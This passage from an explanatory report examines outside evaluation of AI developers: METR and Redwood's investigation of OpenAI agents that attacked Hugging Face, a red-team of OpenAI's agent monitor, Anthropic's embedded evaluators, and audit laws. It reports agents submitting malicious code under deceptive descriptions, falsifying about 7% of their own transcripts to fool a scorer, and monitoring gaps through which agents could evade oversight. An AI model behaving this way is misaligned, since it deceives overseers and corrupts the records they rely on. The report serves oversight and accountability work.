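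OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. A collection chosen this way can omit most of what happened and still look thorough, because everything in it concerns the attack. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader set of data that would give them more assurance. They offered to proceed without it if they could state the limitation clearly, and OpenAI chose that option, saying the extra data would take substantial time to assemble.

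During the second visit, the researchers found a way to measure how much their transcripts were missing. Agents had written every message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts would show each one being written. The researchers took 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15. OpenAI later traced six, which still left most of them unaccounted for. In the draft they submitted on 7 August, the researchers warned that their transcripts seemed to hold a minority of the activity and that they could be missing important events.

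OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for messages it had failed to match, it estimated the share at roughly 30%. The sampling error on the 25% was only about five percentage points either way, so it could not explain the shortfall. On 12 August OpenAI sent the researchers this result and invited them back to study a fuller set.

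The new set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. OpenAI had selected ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, a rule the researchers could understand and check more easily than a selection based on signs of intrusion. They now had about 1,300 transcripts and tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, identified a likely author for six more, and could not trace the last one. If the transcripts had accounted for only 90% of all the messages, a random sample of 100 would have done that well about three times in 10,000.

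The researchers concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. The data captured only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

When UNSCOM investigated Iraq's growth medium, it also compared two records that should have agreed, but one of them came from foreign suppliers. The researchers at OpenAI got both records from the company. Their test covered only agents that used the main board, so an agent that communicated only in other ways could be missing from both records. The researchers found signs of other channels but thought these carried a small minority of the communication.

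OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data, particularly because its own larger test confirmed a result that made its earlier selection look poor. The draft report probably influenced the decision too, because without the new data the researchers would have published a report saying they had seen only a minority of the evidence.

### Analysis by the suspects' relatives

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). Even at one million tokens each, the full set would have held about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time at 250 words a minute. The researchers had six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

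OpenAI gave the researchers about $400,000 of free computing. It also raised their limit on model use from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of what some of the searches found.

The analyst agents' work was often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. "It was very credulous," Wijk told The New York Times.

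The researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, although they saw no sign that it had. Like the inspectors in the American warhead test of 1967, they depended on an instrument that their host controlled. They said the work would have been completely infeasible without it in the time available.

### Logs that the agents had falsified

On the second-to-last day of the investigation, the researchers discovered that some of the transcripts were wrong. At least 96 of them, about 7%, did not match what the agents had done. The agents had falsified these records because they mistakenly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they had worked on ways to make the transcripts look innocent.

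The researchers would have published without this finding if OpenAI had not invited them back for a third visit. An earlier search of the transcripts for deception had missed it.

The falsified entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot once someone looked. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, apparently without trying to disguise it. But the researchers expected the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, because their automated search had missed cases they already knew about. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to find. The researchers saw no agent succeed in rewriting an earlier part of its own transcript by 13 July, but they could not rule out that one did so later, after agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer and only rarely seemed interested in deceiving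 people. But Cotra pointed out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the same methods would affect transcripts a human might review.

In the weapons cases, a false record usually meant that someone on the supplier's side had lied, as when Iraqi officials "recreated" delivery documents. A reviewer could therefore judge the record partly by judging the people who supplied it. At OpenAI, staff could have truthfully said that the transcripts they handed over were complete and unaltered, and still have supplied false information. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers found no reason to doubt it. Interviews might not have exposed the problem either, because the staff learned what the agents had done largely from the same logs.

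Anyone reviewing an AI developer's documents therefore has to consider both whether the company is honest and whether its AI systems could have altered the records about themselves. Checking a small sample offers little protection. A reviewer who opened ten of these transcripts at random would have had about an even chance of picking a falsified one, and would then have had to notice a few false lines in a very long log.

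Working on OpenAI's premises did not solve this problem, because the researchers read the same logs there that OpenAI could have sent them. Records that the agents could not reach would help more. For instance, Hugging Face's report that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July matched the transcripts. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that log AI systems' actions as critical to security, since the systems may start covering up their own misbehaviour.

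### What OpenAI could cut

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report except a general description of the scope and terms. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where OpenAI had cut something, and a statement on the first page said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The report also notes that OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

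OpenAI commented on several drafts of the researchers' report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in places as a result. OpenAI also used their findings in its own analysis, so its version of events could reflect their conclusions. The researchers could not respond to OpenAI's report in theirs, because they did not see it before both were published on 26 August. Checking its claims was also outside their remit.

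### Three weeks with the monitoring system

The second job overlapped with the first and ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from each organisation tested the system that OpenAI uses to detect when agents working inside the company act against its intentions. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether agents could disable or bypass it. The public account is Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

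Although the two researchers had escorts and used company-issued devices, they had access to OpenAI's code, its internal documentation, and the monitor's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. METR had not obtained this kind of detail from its questionnaire to four companies earlier in the year.

The researchers found several new weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring. They also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. That would leave 6% to 25% of the traffic outside the system. The monitor could also miss bad behaviour in the traffic it covered. If it recognised 80% of that behaviour, and bad behaviour were spread evenly across all traffic,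 it would catch between 60% and 75% of the total. It would catch less if agents that meant to misbehave preferred the unmonitored part.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a short summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and Soni and Mehraj reported that, unlike in some previous evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers cannot tell whether the monitoring summary has important gaps, whereas they can see where the important gaps are in the Hugging Face report.

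There was good reason to keep the details private, because a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, possibly including AI agents. The ExploitGym agents had read the benchmark's published paper to work out how the scorer might catch them. But that risk does not explain why the researchers could not say whether OpenAI had made redactions, since saying so would not have revealed any weakness.

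OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. They tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. The summary published on 22 October described a system that was three months out of date, and the public had only OpenAI's statements about the current one.

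### Whether this counts as independent

Some readers of the Hugging Face report argued that it should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing, and kept the right to redact. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The New York Times that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She thought AI companies could allow the same access.

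The researchers conceded part of this. They had worried about staying on good terms with companies, as METR usually does, and about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but the researchers stood by their substantive conclusions. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reported that the two organisations described the monitoring test as a pilot of deep access that was not meant to give the public full transparency about OpenAI's system. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

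OpenAI does not seem to have dictated the findings of the Hugging Face investigation. The report included the poor coverage of the first data set and the falsified logs, both unflattering to the company. OpenAI's influence on which questions the researchers asked is harder to dismiss, because the excluded subjects included the ones most likely to embarrass its management. If METR and Redwood had refused the terms, however, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account, which covered the whole two months but in less depth.

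## Employee-like access at Anthropic and embedded assessors at OpenAI

The outside researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 stayed for a few days or weeks. Anthropic then tried an arrangement closer to a posting. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

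Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this a month earlier. In an essay on 12 September, he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that the first step of his plan was to put outside evaluators inside the companies.

### What the six can see and publish

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may matter more than the laptops. When METR sent questionnaires to four companies earlier in the year, it received only answers that superiors and lawyers had checked. Someone working in the building can hear that a safety test broke last week and go and look at it.

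Customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, the architecture of the models (the design of the neural networks) remain off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak details of its architecture. It says that it generally tries to share them when the question is important enough, but each case needs internal approval. Some safety questions, such as how much hidden computation a model can do between visible words, depend on the architecture, so a reviewer who cannot see it has to take part of the answer on trust.

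METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer could not even disclose the redactions. A public objection doesn't let readers judge who is right, but it shows them that the evaluator and the company disagree.

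The six also work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic reported that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the group's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but METR's earlier pilot with four companies showed that such separation also keeps out useful criticism.

### The lower tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR's publication rights in the third tier are similar, and the tier differs from the second mainly in access.

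SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic had recently found that it had been wrong on this subject. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, and raised its estimate of the risk from known types of weapon.

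Anthropic has a good reason to control what SecureBio publishes, since an exact description of a weakness in a weapons filter would help people trying to get past it. But a right to redact would be enough to prevent this. A right to approve publication also lets Anthropic block conclusions that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

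The company is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on tests of its models, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators post inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so the regulator stations people there to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

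In the United States, federal law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. A bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings. METR's team, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, it would damage its reputation and perhaps break a contract, but no regulator would penalize it for obstructing an examination.

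The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks get teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and nobody looks at the rest. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic, because companies rarely give outsiders this kind of access voluntarily.

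Krell is right that the volume of material will overwhelm six people, but they do not have to read all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's staff write 2,000 relevant documents in a month and the team reads 200 of them at random. If 20 of the 2,000 would reveal a problem, the team has about an 88% chance of reading at least one. If only one would, the chance is 10%. A small team that can choose what it reads can therefore catch widespread problems but will usually miss an isolated one, unless an employee tells them where to look.

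Rotation also guards against the misplaced trust that Britain and Norway warned of after their warhead exercises. A team of six can hardly rotate, and Anthropic has asked its staff to treat the team's members as colleagues.

METR has more freedom than a bank examiner to publish its findings. Bank regulators keep their examination reports confidential, but the reports are still useful because the regulators can act on them. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its findings have an effect only if Anthropic accepts them or other people read them and respond. Redacting METR's findings therefore does more to weaken them than confidentiality does to weaken a bank examination.

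### Eleven weeks of internal data

By 23 November 2026, METR had not listed any report as the embedded team's work. It had listed two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one dated 20 October on the section about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one dated 5 November on the section about automated research and development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentioned a separate METR inquiry into hacking by AI agents. METR had published its findings on OpenAI's agents in August, but it had listed no report on incidents involving Claude. It had tested Anthropic's monitoring systems in March, before the arrangement began.

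The most informative result of deep access at Anthropic was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also published on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that this work had begun well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is therefore evidence of what an evaluator can learn from a company's internal data, but it does not test the October arrangement.

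The question was how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. If each model helps to build a better successor sooner, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development. In its August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

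METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It received measurements from several stages of training, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. It also interviewed the staff responsible. According to Rodriguez, METR said Anthropic had shared much more than METR expected.

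METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was unsure how far the acceleration carried over to broader, less well-defined tasks.

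Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR had scores for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and that were better than any it had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one model, Claude Mythos, had been an isolated jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument fails once the internal models are included. An analyst outside the company, using only public models, could have done the same calculation correctly and got the lower figure.

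METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of this came from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work by AI would soon matter more.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure can coexist with a mere doubling of progress. If 55% of the time on a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes

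0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

or about half the original time. The staff may also have overestimated. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had in fact made them 19% slower. METR considered the Anthropic reports hard to interpret, and it had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year for relying on a survey of its own staff.

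The comparison with the past is another weak point, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledged. If a normal pace in those years would have been a quarter faster than the one METR measured, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The estimate may also be too low. For example, some of the growth rates seemed to have risen further in the most recent months.

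### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, not just the narrow categories it announced for the embedded team. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, according to Rodriguez, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

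The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the hidden material could plausibly be read in several ways, that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together, and that its own team disagreed. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

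McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. The second argument is serious, and it resembles the IAEA's reason for shielding information that would help others build weapons. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider cannot tell how much was redacted for safety.

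In May 2026 METR had reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject, relying mostly on documents and written answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR could explain why Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but it had little internal data to make its own estimate, whereas by November it could give a point estimate and a range.

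This cannot be attributed to better access alone. The May review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, while the November assessment included stronger, unreleased ones. METR was also criticising Anthropic's case in May but making its own in November. Six months had passed as well, and an effect that was hard to see in February might have been obvious by October even to a reviewer with worse data.

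METR may also not have needed to be on the premises for most of the calculation, since a company could send benchmark scores to an evaluator anywhere. The longer engagement probably helped more with the search for bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest view. A reviewer who received only one set of documents would not have had the later information that led to these changes.

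Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review. Readers could follow nearly all of METR's conclusions and reasoning when it had seen less, but had to take much of the reasoning on trust after it saw much more.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, compared her colleagues' assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's August statement that it had not reached the threshold may still have been true. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report covered the period up to 15 July, including one unreleased model. METR's estimate is for October, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then.

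The answer also depends on whether the line measures total progress or only AI's contribution. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled but AI is responsible for only 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8, slightly below two. With the same share, the AI multiplier would be about 1.24 at METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.6 at its upper figure of 3. METR's evidence therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic is over the line, though it makes a flat denial hard to defend.

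Anthropic had reasons to report a lower figure and reasons to report a higher one. A company that has crossed a threshold it set for itself owes the public the safeguards it promised, which favors a lower figure. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors may well like to hear that its products are improving twice as fast.

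thezvi argued that the assessment contained little news, because AI companies' employees had been saying the same thing for some time and people should have believed them. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is well informed about these companies, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If specialists discounted what employees said, an evaluator that does not sell the models could give them evidence that employees could not. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

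### OpenAI's four assessors

UA.News noted in October that OpenAI had also promised to bring evaluators inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of examining what happens inside AI models.

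| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | None named in October | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier | METR (six people) | Similar to an employee's, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
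| OpenAI, embedded assessors | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR can look into any subject at Anthropic that isn't in a closed category, while an assessor at OpenAI can look only into subjects the two sides have put in the agreement. The Hugging Face investigation had an agreed scope of this kind, and OpenAI's response to the early alerts fell outside it. An agreed scope puts the burden on the evaluator to name subjects in advance, but much of what matters inside a company is something nobody thought to ask about before the work began.

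"Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company, so the value of OpenAI's terms depends heavily on how it applies them. Delays can matter as much as redactions, since a report on a fast-changing system may be out of date when it appears. But OpenAI has four assessors with different skills, while Anthropic has only METR in its top tier. If the four assessors' scopes overlap, one may notice what another has missed.

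### Who publishes and who chooses

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters also reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the disputes kept arising because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk. The November assessment is an example, since the methods that speed up Anthropic's research are both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of how fast the danger is growing.

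On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees are unlikely to contradict the company in front of a manager.

Experts also questioned the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic says that its evaluators must have no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Such rules stop an evaluator from profiting from a lenient verdict, but a company can still choose an evaluator that it expects to be lenient, or decline to renew the terms of one that was not. METR's November estimate is some evidence that a chosen evaluator can still reach a conclusion that is awkward for the company.

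The companies' fear of leaks also has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from several rival AI companies will attract more such attempts. Keeping METR's team on Anthropic's own hardware reduces this risk because the files can stay there. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, the six would have to leave most of their evidence behind.

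## Laws and proposals for AI audits: who may enter and what they may see

METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, and OpenAI sets the terms for its assessors' access. Lawmakers have begun to require some outside scrutiny, mostly through documents. Of the rules below, only Illinois's law requires a company to hire an auditor, and none gives a public official the right to enter an AI company's offices.

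| Rule | What the developer must provide | Entry to premises | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published documents, and summaries for the state | None | No audit required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a registration statement | None | No audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Much the same, plus the materials an auditor reasonably needs | For the auditor only, if the developer insists on review at its offices | The developer |
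| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents on request, and technical access to the model | None | The European Commission |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | The developer |

### Documents in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable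 schedule it specifies.

The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Its documents commit it to specific claims, as a country's nuclear declaration does, but the law creates no inspectors to check them. The state has to rely on the company's own reports of serious incidents, which are due within 15 days, or on someone who comes forward.

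SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company approaches using outside assessors, but does not require it to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect announce "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. The group expected that, without outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

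New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and makes large developers register with a new office and pay for it. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company can incur them by breaking its own framework. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which examines banks, but the Act gives the office no comparable power to examine AI developers. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could require more documents. Earlier drafts included a third-party audit, which the final law dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

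Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. A model trained with less than the threshold falls outside the definition, however capable it is.

### Auditors in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

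The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models.

The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. It does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents and data.

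In Illinois, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal, to protect secrets and security. Working on site is thus a restriction the company can impose on its auditor, whereas American inspectors had a right to be at the factory gate at Votkinsk. Working on site may still let the auditor see more than the company would send out, but the auditor can take away little as evidence.

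The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, and examines its internal controls. The auditor does not directly assess whether the models are safe, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This improves on California's law, since a company that ignores its own framework would now have to hide this from someone with access to internal material.

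The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but no state body has an explicit right to see it (DLA Piper, 2026). The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state comes to possess them, so legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain them, perhaps in a lawsuit.

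The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, and covered staff can use a state hotline. These employees could point out material that the company had not given its auditor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December the White House listed xAI as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

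The signatories of the White House AI accord committed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all this. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outsider assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The signatories did not specify what the outsider may see, or promise to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to develop standards together.

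The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

When the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each is also due to form its internal team and announce a plan for its technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. So the companies can hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline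 for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Because the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors might already satisfy it. The deadline matters more for companies without such an arrangement.

### Requests and technical access in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives public officials more power than any of the American rules. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

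Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so the company does not choose its examiner. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026.

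Neither article provides for entry to premises. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest ones. Under the AI Act, officials can test the model that a company connects to the interface, but they cannot enter the office and ask an engineer whether the staff use the same model. Source code would help them check this, but they would still depend on the company to supply the right code.

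The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers of such models, separately asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make that word more definite:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access, meaning that they can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. The paper equates this with the Code's "best practice" and thinks it might suit a minor update.
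- **AL2** adds grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and substantial information. This corresponds to "the state of the art" and might suit a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3** gives white-box access, in which evaluators can examine all the internal workings and retrain the model, along with comprehensive information. It corresponds to "more innovative" processes, for cases such as a step change in ability.

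Access to a model's output probabilities helps evaluators when the dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With grey-box access, the evaluator can compute the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear. Retraining the model may also bring out an ability that it has but does not show when asked.

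Time limits also matter, because an evaluator with full access for four days may learn less than one with partial access for a month. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators sometimes got less than a week before release, and their longest category covers anything over 20 working days.

All three levels concern tests of a model, not the company's decisions, so even AL3 would not necessarily have revealed the early alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026.

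### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that cover the whole company. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require more access for the auditor, which may include the model's internal workings, the training process, the use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

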